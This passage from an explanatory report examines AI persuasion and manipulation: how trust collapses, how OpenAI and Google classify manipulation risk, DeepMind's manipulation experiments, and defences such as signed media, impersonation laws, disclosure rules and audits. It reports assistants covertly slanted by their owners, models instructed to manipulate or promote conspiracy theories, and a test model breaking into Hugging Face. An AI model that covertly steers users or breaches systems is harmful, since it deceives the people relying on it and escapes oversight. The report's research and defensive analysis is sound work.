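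This argument supports taking persuasive skill seriously, but there is little direct evidence for it. Nobody has published an experiment in which an AI tries to recruit senior officials, and paid participants who change their minds about a policy have far less to lose than an official deciding whether to join.

### Whether misuse destroys trust

The risk of destroying trust by abusing it deters only people who need that trust to last. A company that slants its assistant's answers risks losing customers, but an impersonator uses someone else's credibility and may not care what happens to it. The CIA didn't need Pakistani parents to trust health workers after its sham vaccination campaign, and children there were harmed when that trust fell.

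How fast trust should fall depends on what the misuse reveals. By the formula in the previous section, one ordinary mistake after 50 correct answers only lowers the estimated chance that the next answer is right from 98% to 96%.

Evidence of a motive should damage trust much more. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that the owner is steering the assistant's political answers. A steered assistant would make a false claim favouring the owner's side in half of those answers, while an honest assistant would do so in 2%. Each such falsehood the user discovers has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.02, or 25. The first raises the user's estimate from 1% to about 20%, and the second to 86%.

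Trust can collapse quickly once people find out that an AI is covertly influencing them, but a careful owner of the AI can delay discovery for a long time by leaving out information instead of lying. Velez and colleagues' stealth chatbot did not drive people away during the study, and an owner who only needed to influence one election might not care if users left later.

Trust can also fall without an attacker. Institutions can weaken it by using AI carelessly, and Simon warns that people may lose faith in elections if they think politicians are using AI to meddle in them, even if this rarely happens. Simon adds that people will probably discount AI claims they dislike, as they already do with claims from politicians and the media. This would limit AI persuasion but also make accurate AI-written information less useful.

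Losing some trust is reasonable when an institution publishes inventions. The question is how much to lose. Suppose that 5.2% of newspaper articles are AI-generated, that the rest resemble human-written ones, and that Russell and colleagues' error rates for the two kinds hold generally. The share of articles with an invented claim is then

0.052 × 41% + 0.948 × 5% ≈ 7%.

A reader who can't tell the two kinds apart should therefore trust the average article only slightly less than before. Simon fears that people will react much more strongly and punish careful newspapers for the mistakes of careless ones, which is plausible but still a prediction.

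McKenna describes another way AI could lose trust. Suppose a health agency uses a persuasive chatbot to promote a new vaccine. Even if everything the chatbot says is true, people who doubt the vaccine will see the chatbot as a tool of the other side and may campaign against it. Rules that allow AI to persuade people only of true conclusions would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what is true.

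### How AI developers classify persuasion

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the most serious risks from its models. It tracked persuasion alongside risks such as hacking in its first Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would have reached the "Critical" level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. No experiment has found anything close to this level of persuasion, which is a definition of superpersuasion.

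In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the persuasion category. To be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk. Zvi accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

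The decision makes more sense for some threats than others. An outsider's chatbot changes opinions slowly, and the changes mostly fade, so this threat fits the last criterion poorly. A trusted adviser could cause irreparable harm by misleading one official about one irreversible decision.

Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's formal list of risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The framework defines three tiers of increasing capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, and OpenAI does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm from manipulation would be. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

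Monitoring can help catch outsiders and impersonators, who may leave traces when they use OpenAI's models. It is a weaker safeguard against an owner, because the company would be monitoring itself. The framework's examples of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, also fit manipulation poorly, because a slight slant in millions of answers isn't a single incident.

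In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It had concluded that an upcoming model might have reached its critical level for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, still includes this level but labels it exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations through its interactions with people, in ways likely to result in severe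 harm.

Google recommends less protection against theft for a model capable of manipulation than for one that could automate AI research. It argues that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. These are fair points about an outsider with a stolen model, but they are less reassuring about a trusted assistant, since people are unlikely to defend themselves against a slant they haven't noticed.

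The threshold also covers only interactions with the model, but a forged news video or an AI-written newspaper article can mislead people who never interact with an AI. Google considers its existing background checks and access restrictions sufficient protection against insiders. These measures could stop a rogue employee, but not a decision by the company's leaders.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by many governments, divides the subject differently. It places "influence and manipulation" under malicious use but covers risks to human autonomy separately under systemic risks, which allows for harm that nobody intends. According to The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026), the report found limited evidence that malicious actors were using AI to manipulate people, or that internet users were widely sharing manipulative AI content.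 That matches the weak results of known campaigns, but attempts by outsiders and impersonators are also the easiest to detect.

### Whether the tests measure trust

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's test for manipulation in detail. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investments and food supplements. A control group read cards that favoured one side. The other participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly argued for one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as fear and guilt. In the other, they did not ask for these tactics and told it not to deceive people.

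On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did. Manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when the researchers asked for them and 8.8% when they didn't. The two versions' effects did not detectably differ, so manipulation had no clear advantage there over ordinary one-sided argument. But *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the AI was least effective on health. On supplements, the version without instructions to manipulate was even less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences.

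After the conversation, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate how knowledgeable, objective and helpful the model seemed, and how much they trusted AI in general. But the researchers did not randomly vary that trust, so the experiments cannot show how much of the effect depended on it.

The comparison with the cards doesn't isolate trust either, because the AI and the cards differed in content and format as well as apparent source. The policy cards supposedly summarized opinions from top Google search results, and the supplement cards contained reviews from a fictional focus group. In the investment and health experiments, participants also thought they were testing a new AI platform, which may have made the model seem more credible than an unknown chatbot.

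These tests are closest to the outsider threat, except that participants are already paying attention. They are not designed to measure what happens after an assistant has given someone good advice for months. King says the next tests will cover audio, video, images and the ability to act on a user's behalf. These additions could make a model more persuasive, but they would not give it a track record.

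Beth Barnes's 2021 proposal comes closer, because an AI passes only if people end up trusting it more than their other sources. A test of the adviser threat could go further by having volunteers use an assistant for several weeks on work they can check, after agreeing that it might mislead them at some point. The researchers would then have it give one harmless false answer that is hard to check, and count how many people act on it. A second group would get the same answer from an assistant they had never used, and the difference between the groups would measure how much the track record added to the assistant's influence.

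## Defences matched to each route

A defence against forged news videos may do nothing about an AI assistant that gives slanted answers. The table groups the main defences by what they protect and shows what is known about their effect on people's beliefs.

| What it protects | Defence | Evidence of an effect on beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The argument | Accuracy rules for models | Experiments show a large effect |
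| The argument | Counter-evidence | Experiments show a large immediate effect |
| The source | Signed records and official channels | Little direct evidence |
| The source | Bans on impersonation | None so far |
| The institution | Labels on AI-written text | Small or no average effect on persuasion |
| The institution | Human sign-off, source checks and correction records | None, mostly proposals |
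| The assistant | Disclosure of purpose and instructions | One experiment found that it halved persuasion |
| The assistant | A tool for checking answers | One experiment found less trust among people who used it |
| The assistant | Outside audits | Audits find errors, but their effect on users is unknown |
| The assistant | Several competing providers | None, a proposal |

### Accurate arguments and counter-evidence

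A developer can limit false arguments by requiring its model to be accurate. In the conspiracy experiments, instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote a theory by about two-thirds without detectably weakening its ability to debunk one.

Some models resist even without that instruction. Costello and colleagues found that, when told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it or refused to help in 78% of conversations, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 tried to promote it in 88% to 97% of theirs. Developers can evidently build this protection into a powerful model, but not all of them do.

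Accurate claims can still add up to a false conclusion. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o still raised belief in the theory by about 11 points without an accuracy instruction and by 5 points with one. A developer's accuracy rule also constrains only people who use that developer's model, so a propagandist can avoid it by running a freely available model instead.

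Counter-evidence works regardless of which model misled people, provided it reaches them. In the conspiracy experiments, an immediate correction more than reversed the effect of the misleading conversation. Chatbots may also be able to counter false beliefs early. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that researchers have used one to counter emerging conspiracy theories before people became attached to them.

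Relying on a chatbot for corrections may leave people less able to spot misinformation on their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real or fake and discussing their answers with an AI. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% during the AI sessions, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. The study is small, but if the result holds, an AI that corrects false beliefs also makes people more dependent on AI, and so more vulnerable if the assistant they use is slanted.

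### Signed records and official channels

A digital signature lets people check who published a file. The best-known standard for signing photos and videos comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A broadcaster that signs a video goes through these steps:

1. Its software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the video.
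2. The software puts the hash in a record with details such as the date and the publisher, then signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the broadcaster has.
3. The broadcaster attaches the record to the video, together with a certificate. In the certificate, a company that has checked the broadcaster's identity vouches for its public key, a number that anyone can use to check its signatures.
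4. The viewer's software computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the signature and the certificate.

If a forger changes the video, the hashes no longer match. The forger can write a new record, but cannot sign it as the broadcaster without stealing the broadcaster's private key or breaking the signature algorithm.

A valid record shows that someone with the broadcaster's key signed this exact file, not that the report is true. If a newspaper publishes an article full of claims a chatbot made up, the newspaper's signature on it will still be valid. Signatures therefore protect against people who impersonate an institution, but not against false text that the institution itself publishes.

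A missing record is weak evidence of forgery until most genuine videos have one. Many websites strip such records when people upload or share a file. Suppose only 10% of a broadcaster's genuine clips still have a valid record when viewers see them, and forgeries never do. A missing record then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, in favour of forgery, so viewers should hardly react to it. If 95% of genuine clips still had one, the ratio would be 1/0.05, or 20.

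A simpler check is for an agency to post all its warnings on one well-known website, where anyone who receives a suspicious warning can look for it. In the United States, only government bodies can register a web address ending in .gov. German voters who saw Operation Overload's fake terror warnings could have looked for them on the intelligence agency's own site, but only if they were suspicious enough to check.

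A genuine channel can still carry false information, as the CDC's statement on vaccines and autism shows. The US government also runs an AI chatbot, America.gov. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and got some right and some wrong answers. Better authentication would only make people more confident that those answers came from the government.

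### Laws against impersonation

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) bans AI from implying that it has a health care licence. The state enacted it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Board of Psychology says the law covers AI that presents itself as a licensed person or uses protected professional titles. According to the text in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, the boards that license each profession enforce the law and can ask a court to stop a violation.

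The experiment by Landrum and colleagues suggests that this law matters most where it stops an AI from passing as a human nurse. People found an "AI nurse" no more credible than ChatGPT, so an AI has less to gain from using that label.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a rule against impersonating governments and businesses since April 2024. The FTC says such impersonation was already illegal, but the rule lets it seek civil penalties and compensation for victims.

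The rule was written for scams, and according to the version on CustomsMobile, last checked in February 2026, it applies only if the deception is "likely to affect a person's choice of, or conduct regarding, goods or services". A fake passport office that charges for renewals meets this condition, but a forged warning about an attack on a polling station probably does not. The FTC has also considered extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* announced an informal hearing on that proposal, which the agency does not appear to have adopted.

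These laws can deter companies and people whom American authorities can reach, but are unlikely to deter a Russia-aligned propaganda campaign. A court order that arrives after an election also cannot undo a forgery's effect on the vote.

### Europe's transparency rules

Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to AI. Houthoff's *AI Act* explains that organizations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text they publish on matters of public interest.

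Developers must also mark AI output so that software can recognize it, for example with an invisible pattern in an image's pixels. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so this duty now applies to both old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission has published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply, but Ropes & Gray, another law firm, warns that national authorities may interpret the duties differently.

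Labelling chatbots will probably do little to limit persuasion, since the label made no detectable difference in the British disclosure experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their result does not settle whether labels help on social media, where people may not know who or what made a post.

Article 50 exempts publishers from labelling AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Many newspapers could meet this condition, so their readers may see no label. In those cases, the law in effect relies on human review to catch errors.

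### Controls inside institutions

Human review protects readers only if the reviewer checks the text. South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft AI policy that contained fictitious references, so senior approval is not enough. A better sign-off would name one person who had opened every source and confirmed that it supported the claim it was cited for.

Such a check takes little time. Checking a random 20 of the South African draft's 67 academic citations, instead of ten, would have raised the chance of finding a fake from about 64% to 89%. If each citation took five minutes, an invented but plausible figure, checking all 67 would have taken less than six hours.

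Checking that a source exists is not enough, because an AI can cite a real study for a claim the study does not support, or leave out studies with conflicting results. To catch omissions, a reviewer has to know the subject or search for contrary evidence. Institutions that adopted AI to save time will be tempted to skip this step.

Disclosure creates a different problem, because the German flu vaccine experiment suggests that an honest institution may lose credibility to one that uses AI just as much but doesn't say so. Explaining who had checked the text as part of the disclosure might reduce this loss, but this needs testing.

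Institutions could also publish a record of their corrections. Readers could then estimate how often an institution makes mistakes, instead of judging it by the one scandal they remember. But a simple count of corrections would make careful institutions look worse, because those that search hardest for errors will find the most. The record would therefore have to show how many documents the institution had checked, as well as how many contained an error.

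### Oversight of assistants

The owner of a popular assistant is the hardest threat to defend against from outside, because the owner can slant its answers through instructions that users never see. In the British experiment, disclosing a chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its effect, with an estimated reduction on all 60 policies.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest EU rules on political advertising as a model for such disclosures. Those rules require advertisers to identify political advertisements and name their sponsors, but they do not govern chatbots. Under an equivalent rule for assistants, users would learn who had paid to influence an answer and what instructions the assistant had on that subject.

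A dishonest owner could publish false instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. They also warn that people may stop noticing a disclosure they see every day. Honest owners would have a reason to resist the rule too, because in the experiment disclosure made people judge the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly and support stronger penalties against it.

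Outside audits do not depend on the owner's honesty. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, turned false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia into questions for chatbots and search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

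The chatbots did worse on election questions. Just before the 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that the chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates.

Auditors can also check an assistant's sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) splits each answer into individual claims, then tests whether the page cited for each claim supports it and is credible. This method would catch an assistant that relies on propaganda sites, but not one that leaves out half the evidence.

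An auditor could look for omissions by asking about a policy many times and counting the arguments on each side. Suppose an assistant should give equal numbers but makes 55% of its arguments in favour. No single user would notice, but an auditor with a random sample of about 780 independent arguments would have an 80% chance of detecting the slant. The auditor would need to use ordinary accounts so that the assistant's owner could not give them special answers.

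An audit can measure how far an assistant's answers depart from a standard of fairness, but people still have to agree on the standard, which is the hard part. Giving equal numbers of arguments for each side may be reasonable for a tax proposal, but it would badly misrepresent the research on vaccines and autism.

Having several competing providers would let users switch assistants and compare answers. GPT-5.2 and its rivals reacted differently to the same instructions, which suggests that one company's model can resist instructions that another's will follow. But comparing answers helps much less when the assistants make the same mistakes. If two assistants are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong about once in 400 questions. If half of each assistant's errors come from a shared source, both are wrong about once in 40.

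### A tool for checking a chatbot's answers

Users could also check answers themselves. Mengqi Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who introduced the machine heuristic, tested a way to encourage this at Penn State in *Chat but Verify*. In their study, 477 American adults tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, some of it absurd. One claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

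The researchers randomly varied two things. One was the assistant's style. The more conversational version used greetings and small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat, and displayed its replies letter by letter as if it were typing. The other was the chance to check the information:

- one group had no way to check
- one saw a cue about checking but could not act on it
- one had to click a button to check before continuing
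- one could click the button or skip it.

People trusted the more conversational assistant more, even though its information was false. The conversational style weakened what Liao and Sundar call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of human judgment. It did not make the assistant seem more accurate or objective. The style therefore gave the assistant source credibility unrelated to its reliability.

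The cue alone made little difference. Trust fell only among people who checked the information, mainly because they then found it less credible. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to use the tool, 61 did, according to the Russian news report *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (Век, 2026). People who choose to check may already be more suspicious, so the group that had to check is a better test of the tool's effect.

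Even a perfect tool protects only the people who use it, and in ordinary life that may be far fewer than half. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), 63 people described how they used chatbots for health information. Only 12 said they cross-checked it, while 30 followed the advice. A developer could make checking compulsory for subjects such as medicines, where a mistake can do serious harm. Requiring it for everyday questions as well would make less sense, because people would quickly tire of it.

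The scripted chat ensured that everyone saw the same claims, but people might behave differently with an assistant they use every day. All the information to be checked was false, so the experiment shows that checking can reduce misplaced trust, but not whether it leaves people with the right amount of trust in true answers.

### The cost of general distrust

A warning that makes people doubt everything also makes them less likely to believe true claims. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information.

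Some of that scepticism may come from how researchers design these studies. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that people can become more sceptical when a study shows them more false items than true ones. They may have learned that most items are false. The statement also covers prebunking, which teaches people to recognize manipulative techniques before they meet them. Prebunking may slightly lower trust in ambiguous but real news, though a recent meta-analysis found that, overall, it improves people's ability to tell true from false.

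People can also use warnings to discredit accurate sources. Telling Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it less effective at correcting their mistaken beliefs about economics. A public campaign against AI persuasion could do the same to a chatbot that gives good medical advice.

A useful defence has to lower trust in false messages more than in true ones. Checking a message's signature or source can do this, because genuine and fake material give different results. A general reminder that AI can be wrong doesn't help people tell which answers to doubt.

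### Raising acceptance of reliable information

How much more depends on how common false messages are. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, built a simple model to compare reducing acceptance of misinformation with increasing acceptance of reliable news. On average, its score is

100 × (share of reliable news × share of it that people accept − share of misinformation × share of it that people accept).

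The main version assumes that 5% of the news people see is misinformation, and that they accept 30% of it along with 60% of reliable news. The starting score is then

100 × (0.95 × 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.30) = 55.5.

If nobody accepted any misinformation, the score would rise to 57.0, a gain of 1.5 points. Raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 62% would increase it to 57.4, so a rise of about 1.6 percentage points in acceptance of reliable news would raise the score as much as eliminating belief in misinformation. Acerbi and colleagues estimate the figure at about one percentage point, using simulations in which individuals varied at random.

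The same formula shows how a well-meant warning can do harm. Suppose a campaign lowers acceptance of misinformation from 30% to 20% and acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 59%. The score falls from 55.5 to about 55.1, because people see 19 reliable items for every false one.

The result depends on misinformation being rare. Acerbi and colleagues took their estimate that misinformation makes up 5% of the news people see from studies of the United States and Europe. Those studies classified news by its source rather than checking each story, and Acerbi and colleagues caution that the figure may be higher elsewhere. If AI doubled it to 10%, acceptance of reliable news would have to rise by about three percentage points to match the effect of eliminating belief in misinformation. But large numbers of AI-written falsehoods would change the share only if people saw them, and most known forgeries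 had almost no audience.

The model also gives every item equal weight. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2023) stresses that misinformation can do serious harm. If accepting a false story did ten times as much harm as accepting a true one did good, acceptance of reliable news would have to rise by about 16 points to do as much good as eliminating belief in misinformation. A false story that leads someone to refuse cancer treatment could easily be that harmful.

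Acerbi and colleagues reply that reliable information could counter each false story, so accepting it would do as much good as believing the false story would do harm. They add that most misinformation seems to have little effect. Their first point is right in principle, but most true newspaper stories do not counter a dangerous falsehood. The model's average is therefore a better guide to general news than to a rumour about a medicine.

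It also compares hypothetical changes, not actual campaigns, and raising acceptance of reliable news by even two points may be difficult. Acerbi and colleagues cite several studies in which people found a story and the news organization more credible when a box explained who had covered the story and why. Labels rating the reliability of news sources have had inconsistent effects, although in one study they improved the quality of the news read by the 10% of people with the poorest news diets.

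Encouraging people to trust institutions also makes sense only if the institutions remain reliable. If 7% of newspaper articles contain an invented claim, as estimated, then about 93 of every 100 extra articles that readers accept would contain none. If AI wrote every article and made errors at the rate Russell and colleagues found, that number would fall to 59. An institution that wants more trust has to check its AI-written text first.
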